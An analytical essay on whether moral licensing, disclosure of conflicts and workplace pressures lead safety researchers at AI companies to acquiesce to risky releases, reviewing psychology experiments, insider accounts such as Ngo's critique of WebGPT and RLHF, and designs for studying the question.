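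Surveys give mixed results on whether moral licensing leads employees to harm their employer. In one survey of 468 employees, helpful employees felt more licensed, and those who felt licensed reported more misconduct against other people but less against the organisation. Two studies of employees with abusive bosses linked abuse to more misconduct against the organisation, but only among employees whose partners described them as very helpful at work. The second study, which measured behaviour on successive days, found that when employees with an abusive supervisor did more to help that supervisor one day, they did more to harm the supervisor and the organisation the next.

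The pattern among abused employees suggests that moral licensing might also make safety researchers more willing to defy their employer, a possibility that the usual version of the worry leaves out. Objecting to a launch, refusing an instruction or taking a complaint to the press can feel disloyal, but a researcher who thinks she has given the company three excellent years may feel entitled to do it. Licensing frees people to do what they already want to do, and some safety researchers want to object. The studies only hint at this effect, because retaliating against a bully isn't the same as objecting on principle.

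*Influence of organizational citizenship behavior on prosocial rule breaking* examines breaking rules for the organisation's benefit, which is closer to acquiescence. It argues that helpful employees are more likely to do this because helping improves their moral self-image. An example would be skipping the last three weeks of a test so that the company can launch on time. Unlike shirking, this brings the employee no direct gain. But helping a colleague and bending a rule for the company could both come from devotion to the organisation, in which case the employee is behaving consistently rather than licensing. The paper measures moral self-image to try to separate these explanations, although people who are devoted to their company may also think well of themselves.

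Burbano and Chiles found a further hint of licensing by people's own good deeds. In their larger experiment, workers who said they volunteered and donated more than most were three percentage points more likely to shirk and four points more likely to claim a false bonus. Their earlier experiment also showed more misconduct among volunteers. They conclude that people's own good deeds may license misconduct even though their employer's don't.

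The workers had reported their good deeds after doing the job, so some who cheated might have exaggerated their charity to feel better. To check this, Burbano and Chiles surveyed the workers again four months later under another employer's name. About half replied, most gave similar answers, and the link with misconduct remained, so guilt on the day is unlikely to explain the result. The second survey doesn't rule out that people who lie about phone calls also lie about charity whenever they are asked. Differences in misconduct can also have causes other than licensing. Workers with a college degree were also about four percentage points more likely to shirk and to claim false bonuses, and few people would attribute that to moral licensing.

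### Admitting a conflict of interest

Safety researchers at AI companies have a conflict of interest because the employer they are meant to restrain pays their salaries. Disclosing the conflict is the standard professional safeguard, but disclosure may also cause moral licensing.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in 2005 on how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those whose incentive was kept secret, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is licensing, meaning that the advisers felt free to exaggerate more because they had given fair warning. Another is that they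 gave higher numbers strategically because they expected people to discount their advice.

Cain and his colleagues found similar effects in later experiments, but other work has shown that disclosure doesn't always backfire, and its effect seems to depend on the setting. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, many avoided one because they would have to disclose it. Sah has also found that disclosure can make advice less biased when it reminds advisers of a professional duty to put the client first.

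In all these experiments, the lapse was misleading a client for the adviser's own financial gain. A researcher who owns shares in her company could be in a similar position when she tells outsiders that a model is safe. She might admit her bias and then argue for the release more confidently than she would have without the admission. Staying silent about the company's pace is a different kind of lapse, which disclosure might not affect. But the coin-jar result is still a reason not to treat an admission of bias as a protection against bias, and the later work suggests pairing the admission with a clear duty to somebody other than the employer.

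### Good deeds over a day

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence for licensing is *Morality in Everyday Life*, which Wilhelm Hofmann and three colleagues published in 2014. Several times a day, they prompted adults in the United States and Canada on their phones to report whether they had recently done, received, seen or heard about anything moral or immoral. People who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than usual to report doing something bad, and less likely to report another good deed. People who had received a kindness were more likely to do one themselves.

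The study shows that something like licensing can appear in ordinary life over several hours. If it worked the same way in a salaried job, each day's safety work could license lapses that evening, and the pattern could repeat the next day. But Hofmann and his colleagues didn't assign anyone to do good deeds, so something else may explain the sequence. Someone who spends the morning helping a neighbour has less time to help others in the afternoon. Reporting a good deed may also make people more willing to admit to a bad one.

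People's reports of their everyday behavior are also poorly suited to detecting acquiescence. People can remember telling a lie or losing their temper, but they will seldom list a question they didn't ask in a meeting. Researchers would need to know what an employee had noticed and what she would otherwise have said. An experiment could remind some staff of their past safety work, give the others a neutral task, and then count how many in each group raise a flaw planted in a safety report.

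## What AI company staff say and do

Nobody appears to have studied moral licensing among people who work at AI companies, although an unpublished survey or thesis could exist. The critics who come closest to the idea seem to use other words for it, such as rationalisation, motivated reasoning (arriving at the conclusion one already wanted) and deference to powerful people. The direct evidence is what staff say and do in public, such as explaining their choices, arguing with each other, signing statements and resigning. Nobody collected this evidence to test for licensing, and much of it is people recalling events years later.

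### Calling it alignment research

The most detailed criticism from a former insider is *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). Richard Ngo worked on DeepMind's safety team from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to advance AI, and that calling their projects alignment research helped them and the companies justify this.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a researcher had turned a project down, so someone who wants to do the project can pick a favourable story from the many possible ones about the difference it made. Colleagues could have objected, but Ngo says they were afraid to criticise powerful people and tended to assume that everyone meant well. He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power, though he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has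 been bad for the world.

Ngo gives examples from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, and the paper's title presented it as an improvement in alignment. Ngo says that Sparrow was important for the development of Gemini, and quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that a real chatbot needed this kind of training. Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant, the predecessor of Claude, rather than making an existing one safer.

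The commercial value of this work doesn't show that the label was a pretext. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise very capable models, pointed out in a reply to Ngo that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress in alignment will make the products more valuable. Another commenter, who had worked on the AI benchmark study *Safetywashing*, reported that about half of the safety benchmarks the study tested were highly correlated with general capability. This finding measures how much tests of safety and capability overlap, not the motives of the people who use them.

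In Ngo's account, capabilities work itself passes for safety work. This isn't quite licensing, because a researcher with no record of safety work could use the same excuse. The effect resembles that of a moral credential, because the work no longer looks wrong. A good record might still make the excuse more convincing, since a doubtful project sounds more like safety work when a respected safety researcher proposes it.

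### The WebGPT case

WebGPT was an OpenAI project that let the company's language models browse the internet. John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, was working on it when Ngo arrived in 2021. Ngo remembers Schulman giving reasons to see it as an alignment project, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This reasoning was apparently enough to bring in several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

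WebGPT then became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Its models already answered questions, and OpenAI had tuned them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. One member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it left out the unreliable browsing. Ngo considers the launch of ChatGPT one of the events that most accelerated AI in the field's history, because it drew in many billions of dollars.

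This shows how a safety rationale can draw careful people into work that speeds up AI. To show licensing, Ngo would also need evidence, which he doesn't have, that doing such work made the researchers less inclined to object to what OpenAI did with it. He can't recall whether the ChatGPT team justified the launch in terms of safety, and guesses that they expected somebody else to release a similar product if they didn't. The researchers may have believed the argument about honesty and been wrong about where the project would lead.

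In what appears to be his reply to the essay, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao recalls arguing at the time with everyone involved that the honesty rationale was obviously a bad one. Gao was on the reinforcement learning team but stayed off WebGPT and ChatGPT. He studied Goodharting, where a model scores well on a measure while failing at what the measure is meant to capture. If the flaw was as obvious as he remembers, the others may have had a reason to overlook it. But researchers often find each other's projects misguided, and people remember their correct warnings better than their mistaken ones.

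### How much the work mattered

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, disputes that it did much to speed up AI. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) argues that researchers need to build the basic method before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious ways of supervising AI use the same ingredients. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. Christiano also says that progress in RLHF isn't automatically progress in alignment, so he doesn't rely on the label that Ngo criticises.

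His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka objected that ChatGPT's success was mostly due to RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered because it was designed for conversation and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

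They disagreed less about the amount of money than about how much it mattered. Later in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure if total investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion. The $10 billion would then be an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which he guessed would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks.

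Ngo finds this defence suspect. OpenAI had reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and RLHF to those from a model with 175 billion parameters and only supervised training. This seems to make RLHF very important, though the test probably overstated the small model's advantage, because that model had been trained on the judgements of the same group of people who then compared the answers. When pressed on this, Ngo conceded that the true advantage might be much smaller, but he still thought that Christiano should have discussed the result.

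Another objection is about consistency. Habryka recalled that people who defended RLHF research used to say it probably wouldn't happen without them. If so, they also caused its commercial effects. One commenter on Ngo's essay called it accounting fraud to take credit for an action's good effects while assuming the bad ones would have happened anyway. Christiano's position could still be consistent if having the method for a few extra years helped safety researchers more than it helped companies, which might have adopted it anyway once it became profitable. But anyone who argues this has to justify treating the good and bad effects differently.

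These estimates matter because an act counts as a lapse only if it violates the person's own standards. If Christiano sincerely believed that his work sped up AI by a few days and taught the field something important, he had nothing to excuse. Moral credentials could have made him too ready to accept such an estimate, but we can't tell that from the estimate, because a researcher with no moral standing at stake might have reached the same number.

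### Admissions of going along

Ngo reread an old post that criticised the safety community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against the post. He thinks he did so because he was afraid the community would alienate OpenAI, and says he is horrified by how sycophantic he used to be.

Ngo gives a second example from his time at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by reducing a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities once someone learned to use it. Ngo says he flinched from the thought that he should stop taking Altman's claims at face value. He changed his mind when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power and undo the supposed benefit.

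The argument wasn't obviously a rationalisation. A commenter defended a version in which AI would reach any given level of capability earlier but advance from it more slowly, because fewer chips would exist by then. Safety researchers would have less time before dangerous systems arrived but more time to study nearly dangerous ones. Ngo regrets that he avoided asking whether Altman believed the argument.

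Ngo attributes his silence to wanting approval, and he says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He doesn't say his safety work made him feel entitled to let things pass. He wasn't looking for licensing and might have missed it, but the causes he names would apply equally to an employee who did no safety work, such as an accountant.

Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague does alignment research outside the companies, described a similar process in a reply to Ngo. In his view, people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligence only gives them better justifications. He thinks hardly anyone decides to help bring about a catastrophe for money. Moral credentials would also make the work stop looking wrong, but in Kulveit's account the cause is money and status rather than past good deeds.

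The critical essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* puts more weight on the work environment. It argues that long hours among equally well-paid colleagues make it hard for safety staff to keep perspective, and that managers can tell them to do research they never signed up for. They must then comply or lose their jobs, and complying for that reason isn't moral licensing.

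Irving's account of his years in the industry shows that safety work doesn't always put people at ease. When he joined the UK government's AI Security Institute, he wrote that safety research at the companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. Ngo quotes him as saying that the arguments for doing this research were correct in many cases, but "I found them uneasy to live in day to day". If moral credentials had influenced him, his unease should have faded. Moral credits would have left him uneasy, but so would an honest judgement that the work was regrettable and still worth doing.

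The closest example of moral credits is second-hand. In *agrippa's shortform*, a pseudonymous critic, agrippa, attributes to Ngo the reasoning that it is worth tolerating five capabilities researchers for every safety researcher gained. The ratio is agrippa's paraphrase, and agrippa disliked the reasoning. Although this resembles buying an offset, a moral credit excuses an act that remains harmful, whereas on this reasoning the trade reduces harm overall. The reasoning would be correct if one safety researcher removed more risk than five capabilities researchers added, which does not depend on what anyone is entitled to do.

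### Borrowed standing

Ngo writes more about how safety researchers affected other people's judgement. Christiano had predicted the course of AI unusually well and was known for thinking carefully about alignment. According to Ngo, people treated his presence at OpenAI as evidence in favour of the company's research and overall strategy, and he didn't correct them by publicly criticising the company. If so, his reputation made it easier for others to accept OpenAI's acceleration of AI, whether or not it affected his own judgement.

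Ngo describes people being reassured by Christiano's working at OpenAI. This resembles vicarious licensing among people who worked there too, and observer-licensing among those who didn't. But it is often reasonable to treat an expert's choice of employer as information about the employer. The reassurance would be licensing only if Christiano's goodness made people more willing to excuse OpenAI than his reasons for working there justified. Ngo doesn't distinguish licensing from reasonable inference, and his evidence is his own impression of what people thought.

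Ngo also complains that the safety community treats charitable donations and personal sacrifices, such as being vegan, as signs that someone can be trusted with power. He distinguishes altruism from integrity, and thinks that criticising powerful people when few others will is much better evidence of integrity. The mistake he describes is close to observer-licensing, because a good deed in one part of life leads people to trust someone in another.

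Marks described a related worry while trying to summarise Ngo's view. A recruiter could tell a candidate for a capabilities job that joining the company would indirectly support safety work like his. Marks thought this concern made sense, but Ngo said it was only part of what he meant. Nobody reported a recruiter actually saying this. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* similarly predicts that a company's apparent seriousness about safety will attract idealistic capabilities researchers, who will already feel reassured when they arrive.

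In some circles, safety work at an AI company earns no moral standing. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Habryka wrote that working at a frontier company considerably damages a person's reputation among the people immediately around him, especially if the person worked on capabilities. Another commenter deliberately keeps a social distance from anyone who has joined one. Others described a wider community in which company staff have high status because they are seen as experts and have plenty of money. A safety researcher might therefore be respected at work but not in some social circles. If licensing depends on reputation, it should be weaker for researchers who care most about what the companies' critics think.

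### Staying and disagreeing

Some critics think that a company's safety culture is sincere but gives way whenever it becomes expensive, and that staff then change how they see themselves to fit what the company did. They think people who can't do this resign or lose their jobs. This theory is hard to test because contented staff and unhappy departures both fit it. Evidence against it would have to come from people who stay for years and continue to disagree openly.

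Gao seems to be such a person. By his own account, he opposed the rationale for WebGPT, and when OpenAI turned out to be investing heavily in chips, he was saying "i told you so". He also thinks the argument for making models better at conceptual research so that they can help with alignment is very tenuous, and he wishes the people now doing this would stop. Ngo names him as one of the few employees who now criticise their own company better than Christiano did. His case shows that a person can do safety work at a frontier company and still question it, but not how common this is.

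Gao mainly concluded from the essay that he had been right all along, although he accepted that his reasoning was probably flawed in other ways. A record of seeing through colleagues' excuses could also make someone overconfident that he would notice his own. But Gao does seem to revise his views about himself. He no longer endorses the case for his earlier research on Goodharting, and claims only that it didn't advance capabilities.

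Marks was less oppositional. He agreed with Ngo that if he was following the same policy as Christiano and it had made things worse, he should change what he worked on. But before accepting that it had, he wanted to see the benefits weighed against the harms. For example, current models mostly don't cause havoc, and they write out much of their reasoning in language that people can check. He thought safety research had helped. He also recognized the harm, comparing some safety work to improving the aim of weapons in a war, where the engineers hope to spare civilians but know that they are also making their army more effective.

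The usual defence of such jobs is that they give access to people and information. Derek Shiller (2024), in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, agreed that safety researchers should avoid a purely ceremonial role if they have other good options. But he doubted that the roles are ceremonial. He also saw some value even in a ceremonial role, because a researcher inside a company can keep track of what it is doing and use that experience later, and because cutting capabilities researchers off from safety concerns seemed bad to him.

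Shiller's argument is about what a safety researcher can do for others, so it could be sound even if licensing occurs. But it depends on the researcher staying alarmed enough to pass the concern on. Access also takes time to become useful, and a researcher who promises to use their experience later can easily keep putting it off.

Marks makes more modest claims about influence. He thinks placing safety-minded people in a company to pressure its leaders is currently a weak plan, and he expects staff to lose influence rapidly as AI systems do more of the research. In his experience, Anthropic's leaders are generally reasonable when safety staff make requests backed by good arguments. He added that if they had fooled him about this, they would probably fool new recruits as well. If he is right, good evidence of danger influences the company more than pressure does, and moral licensing would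 do less harm than feared if it left researchers less willing to push back but they kept producing such evidence.

Marks also advised people choosing a career to consult someone outside the companies, because company staff may overstate the good that they and their employers do. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that disclosing a bias in this way has limits. But unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, Marks also told people how to respond to the bias.

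### What people sign

The July statement on pacing is the largest public act by AI company staff in this debate. In the comments attached to it, many safety researchers still question the industry's speed. The moral credentials they get from safety work haven't made the acceleration look harmless, at least to them.

Moral credits remain possible, because people who use them still see that something is wrong. A researcher could sign the statement in July and approve a hurried release in August, and signing might even make the approval easier. Like writing about one's good qualities in the handwriting experiment, signing is a quick way to affirm one's values, and it is more public and more relevant to the job. If people instead try to be consistent, signatories would be stricter about releases afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared signatories' behavior at work before and after they signed.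 Even that comparison would leave doubt about whether signing caused any change, because they chose to sign.

Signing also carried little risk for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies endorsed the statement, so those who signed weren't resisting their employer. The individual comments are somewhat better evidence, because when a named team leader writes in public that the work needs more time, a competitor or a journalist can use that against the company.

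### Who leaves and who may speak

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, but the reasons for it are often unclear. A commenter gave Ngo some credit for leaving OpenAI, and Ngo declined most of it. He said he left mainly because his team had dissolved, and that he could have stayed with much less research freedom. He thought he deserved more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, because he had less money and prestige then. An outsider would probably have counted his departure from OpenAI as a protest resignation.

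Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and he and Hilton both later worked at a small alignment theory organisation. A commenter on Ngo's essay saw these moves as evidence that prestige hadn't driven their earlier choices. Ngo replied that people gain most of the prestige of working at a leading company within a few years, so they give up little by leaving after that. The moves are consistent with either view, so they don't establish whether prestige drove the earlier choices.

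A lack of resignations is just as ambiguous. Ngo says that Anthropic originally intended not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, that it later did push it, and that no employee had publicly resigned over the change. He suspects that people got used to it gradually. But he also says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, never discussed the intention publicly, which made it harder for employees to respond when the company departed from it. Some may never have heard of the intention, and others may have come to agree with the change. Ngo's count would also leave out anyone who quit over it without saying so publicly.

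Departures also change the makeup of the group left behind. Suppose 100 safety researchers join a company and 30 of them come to think its pace is indefensible. If half of those 30 leave, 15 of the remaining 85 still hold that view, which is 18 percent instead of 30. A survey would show less concern on the team, even though nobody who stayed had become less concerned.

The published testimony also overrepresents people who joined a company and later regretted it. Kulveit pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo is widely admired for leaving OpenAI and warning about its work, and that he had an audience because he had worked there. If he had been more farsighted and refused to join, he would have struggled to get noticed. Kulveit's own group had ideas in early 2023 for making language models more capable, kept them to itself, and got no credit for doing so.

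Many employees also can't say what they think. A commenter on Ngo's essay who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalled that the company monitored everything staff said externally. The communications team could edit or block any statement that might cause controversy online. When researchers were asked whether AI might threaten humanity's existence, the team guided them to call the idea science-fiction alarmism and then bring up health or the climate. Someone studying DeepMind's public statements from those years would have concluded that its safety researchers weren't worried.

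Some people inside the company spent months pressing for a change, after which it became less hostile to acknowledging the risk publicly and let the safety team publish more. The commenter blamed the early resistance on middle layers of the organisation, not its leaders, and said that matters steadily improved. Years later, the commenter was still too trained in caution to say much more. Similarly, Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, but understood that Christiano had internally opposed the strategy of scaling up language models. Public silence is therefore poor evidence that staff accept their company's decisions, and a fair test would have to look at meetings and internal documents.

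Occasionally, staff describe avoiding an internal argument. Marks told Ngo that he now publishes less of his work. Some of it is too routine to be interesting, and some involves Anthropic's private methods. Some would also make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue for publication against colleagues who want to win the race or worry about speeding up competitors. He acknowledged that publishing less might be a bad sign about how well he chooses his projects. Helping competitors go faster is also a safety concern, so even with Marks's explanation, an outsider can't tell whether avoiding the argument is good judgement or a small case of acquiescence.

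### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Safety researchers appear to object publicly more than capabilities researchers do, whereas a strong licensing effect might lead them to object less. The signatories of the July statement whose comments stand out lead work on alignment, oversight and safety evaluations. Kokotajlo and Ngo both worked on governance at OpenAI. Ngo thinks that alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of their size, and that local incentives steer almost every capabilities researcher. Marks sees less of a divide, at least at Anthropic, where he says many capabilities staff care about safety.

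A handful of prominent people can't establish which group objects more often. Even a full count would not settle whether licensing occurs, because the people who choose safety work are more worried to begin with, and that could hide a large licensing effect. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers sign a letter of protest, along with 150 of its 1,000 capabilities researchers. The safety researchers sign at a higher rate, 40 percent against 15. But if 60 of them would have signed had they been just as worried but held a different job, then doing safety work has reduced the number who signed by 20.

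The letter's 40 names could also hide the opposite effect. If only 25 of the same 100 people would have signed in another job, safety work has led 15 more to sign, perhaps because they understand the risks better or because colleagues expect it of them.

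## Telling licensing apart from other explanations

Suppose Ruth approves the Thursday release and, over the next two years, objects to fewer and fewer launches. Licensing could explain the change, but so could several things unrelated to her good deeds. These explanations predict different things about when she objects less, who she objects less to, and what would make her speak up again.

### Reasons to stop objecting

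Unlike the other explanations, licensing requires an earlier good deed, such as Ruth's safety testing. The effect should be stronger when the deed is on the person's mind. If licensing is influencing Ruth, she should be more willing to approve a release in a week when the company has praised her testing than in an ordinary week.

Cognitive dissonance starts with discomfort caused by the compromising act. If dissonance is the explanation, Ruth's opinion of the missing test should change after she signs, not before, as it would with a moral credential. A colleague who signs in his first week should also change his mind, even though he has no good deeds at the company to draw on.

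If Ruth is protecting her pay or status, she should object less before a promotion decision or a date when she receives shares, and more again afterwards. The sums can be large: Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in shares by leaving OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it. People with secure positions should also speak more freely, and thezvi notes that far more than 4 percent of the best-known staff signed the July statement on pacing. But the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, which could explain the higher rate equally well.

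If she has gone quiet because her colleagues are quiet, she should speak up again after moving to a more outspoken team, even though her record of safety work hasn't changed.

Confidentiality rules limit what Ruth can tell outsiders, so we would expect her to keep objecting in internal meetings. But fear of breaking the rules could discourage internal objections too. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying that they had violated policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three feared that the way the company talked about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns, and its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI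 defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, said that it does not dismiss people for raising them. If the researchers' fear is justified, objections should have dropped suddenly that month among both new hires and veterans, whereas licensing gives no reason to expect a drop at that time.

Departures could explain a change in Ruth's team, though not in Ruth herself. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) had left. If departures are the cause, the people who stayed should be objecting as much as before.

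Ruth may also have heard a good argument for skipping the last test, perhaps that it has never found anything the shorter ones missed. If so, only a sound reason for skipping it should persuade her, and that reason should also convince experts with no connection to the company.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Licensing doesn't give Ruth a motive to stay quiet, but her pay or her colleagues' approval could. Evidence that she goes quiet before her shares arrive therefore doesn't rule out licensing. If pay and licensing both affected her, she would go even quieter when she had recently been thinking about her safety record.

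### A study of release decisions

The most direct test is to vary how much people think about their good deeds and keep everything else the same. Researchers could invite safety staff from several companies to a study of professional judgement. They would randomly assign half to describe two occasions when their own work made a model safer, and the other half to describe how they organise their working week.

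Everyone would then read a file on a fictional model much like the one Ruth had to judge, with one long test unfinished. They would decide whether to approve the release, how many weeks to delay it, and whether to object in writing. They would also rate how wrong an early release would be, because moral credentials should lower that rating and moral credits should not.

Half of each group would answer anonymously. The other half would know that colleagues were going to read and discuss their answers. These colleagues would also see what the participants had written about their work, which is necessary for testing the reputation account.

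| Explanation | Effect of the reminder in private | Effect of the reminder before colleagues | What else should change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing through self-image | More approval | More approval | How good the reminder makes people feel about themselves |
| Licensing through reputation | None | More approval | Whether colleagues know about the good deeds |
| Moral consistency | Less approval | Less approval | How central safety is to the person's identity |
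| Dissonance | None | None | Having just approved the release, which should make the missing test seem less important |
| Pay and status | None | None | Whether managers will see the answers |
| Following colleagues | None | None | What colleagues seem to think |
| Confidentiality | None | None | Whether people outside the company will see the answers |
| Who stays | None | None | Including former staff, who should be stricter |
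| Good arguments | None | None | Whether the file gives a sound reason for skipping the test |

The reminder can reveal licensing or consistency, but it should have no effect under six of the nine explanations. To tell those six apart, the researchers would also have to vary the file. For example, they could give some participants a sound technical reason for skipping the test and others a reason with a flaw that an expert ought to notice. They could also ask some participants to rate the test's importance before deciding and others to rate it afterwards.

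Reminding people of their safety work also reminds them that AI is dangerous, which could make them stricter and hide a licensing effect. A third group could therefore describe a danger that someone else's work had reduced. This would remind them of the risk without giving them credit for dealing with it.

The closest existing experiment is Sah and Loewenstein's *Because I'm Worth It*, which surveyed 301 American doctors in specialist training about ten practices that create conflicts of interest, such as accepting gifts from drug companies. The researchers presented the survey as a study of quality of life and values. Some doctors first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, salary and debts, which reminded them of what they had sacrificed for their training. Others answered the same questions and then read that some physicians think stagnant pay and rising debt justify accepting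 gifts. A control group went straight to the questions about the practices.

On a five-point scale of acceptability, the control group averaged 2.86, the doctors reminded of their sacrifices 3.13, and those who also read the justification 3.44. Carnegie Mellon University's *Bad Medicine* reports that 21.7, 47.5 and 60.3 percent of the same three groups were willing to accept gifts. So a few survey questions can change at least what professionals say about a dubious practice in their own field.

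But the doctors recalled hardships rather than good deeds, and may have felt entitled to a reward. They were also judging gifts they would enjoy themselves, whereas a risky release mainly benefits the employer. The study's instructions should ask safety researchers only about what their work achieved, because having them write about the weekends they had given up would test entitlement instead of licensing.

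### Finding enough people

The difference between the reminded doctors and the control group is an effect of about *d* = 0.38. Detecting an effect that large with two equal groups takes about 220 people. Detecting an effect of 0.18, Kuper and Bott's higher estimate for licensing, would take 970.

There may be few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, concluded from what she calls a rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI, while xAI reportedly had two or three. Mentat cautions that the count doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, policy and content moderation are quite different jobs.

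If all 373 took part, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.29. If half took part, the effect would have to be about 0.41 for the same chance of detection. Comparing the two audiences would require a larger study. If licensing had an effect of 0.51 before colleagues, as in the corrected estimate for observed participants, and none in private, detecting that difference would take about 480 people, spread over four groups.

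A survey can get a high response rate if someone senior backs it. At one Pittsburgh hospital, the chief resident emailed all 100 trainees three times, and each would get a $20 voucher if more than 80 percent replied. Sah and Loewenstein report that 93 percent replied. At an AI company, however, an email from the boss might make staff think the boss would see their answers.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal to survey the same population, describes the practical obstacles. The survey team would have to confirm that each respondent works at a frontier company without alerting the employer or linking answers to names, and the proposal concludes that no way of verifying a work email address is risk-free. An ethics board would probably have to approve the survey, since respondents could be risking their jobs. Foreign staff on some US visas have 60 days to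 find a new sponsor if they lose their job. People with that much to lose may answer cautiously even in the "private" half of the study, which would make the difference between the two halves look smaller than it is.

Vicarious licensing would be easier to study, because more than 10,000 people at the four companies don't work on safety, and a sample of 970 would be less than a tenth of them. Researchers could remind some of these employees of what the company's safety team had achieved and then give them the same file. This would test whether the presence of safety researchers makes everybody else less careful, though it wouldn't show whether safety researchers license themselves.

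### Following the same people

A study needs fewer participants if each serves as their own comparison. Ruth could write about her safety contributions before judging one release, then do the neutral task before judging a similar one six months later. Other participants would do the tasks in the opposite order. If a person's two answers correlate at 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.18 takes about 145 people instead of 970. If they correlate at 0.5, it takes about 240. The 373 would be enough in either case, although participants might guess the study's purpose the second time.

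Researchers studying the effect of years of safety work would need to survey people before they joined a company, survey them again every six months, and keep in touch with those who left. If individuals' answers changed over time, departures couldn't be the whole explanation. The change could still have many causes, so the study would also need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a safety post and took another job at the same company. These applicants would have similar worries, salaries and bosses to the safety staff. If willingness to object fell more among the safety staff than in this group, licensing would be a more plausible explanation, though the two groups would still have different colleagues and information.

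A company that already recognises researchers for their safety work could also randomise when it does so. If it planned to honour 60 researchers over a year, it could draw lots to decide the month for each. Licensing predicts that researchers will raise fewer objections in release reviews soon after the praise than soon before it.

### Gao's pledge

The most specific safeguard proposed is a pledge that Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who opposed the case for WebGPT, drafted for safety staff at AI companies. Signatories promise not to work on capabilities. They also promise to consider whether each project does more good than harm, even if the company calls it safety work, and to take it on only if it does. They acknowledge that capabilities work or fake safety work might bring promotion and respect more easily, and promise to resist those incentives. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch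 with people outside the companies whose views on safety the signatories respect, so that those people can criticise their plans.

The ban on capabilities work prevents one kind of lapse, whatever its cause. Gao says it would have kept him from improving RLHF directly, though not from studying how it goes wrong. A critic replied that RLHF is both safety work and capabilities work, that the same will be true of future alignment methods, and that anyone who avoids one must avoid the other. The ban does little to prevent acquiescence. Ruth has never worked on capabilities, and she could keep to the ban perfectly while approving every release. Keeping to it might even license her to approve them, if she gives herself moral credit for refusing capabilities work.

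Judging each project separately works against both versions of licensing. Ruth's past successes don't count towards the next project, so she has no credits to draw on, and a project doesn't qualify as safety work just because its title says "safety". But Ruth still judges her own projects, and one commenter warned that the pledge could encourage motivated reasoning, because someone who has promised to do only beneficial work has one more reason to conclude that her work is beneficial. Another suggested asking instead whether a project comes close to the most good the person could do, with its effect on capabilities counted against it. A third preferred Gao's wording because people naturally overestimate the good they do and need a rule that counteracts this.

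The promise about promotion and respect is aimed at pay and status. Knowing about a temptation may not help much. Most doctors in Sah and Loewenstein's study rejected the suggested justification for accepting gifts, yet reading it had the largest effect on those doctors. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the group shown the justification gave their opinion of it right after the questions about sacrifice, while the other doctors gave theirs at the end of the survey. The doctors who rejected it may therefore not have been comparable across groups.

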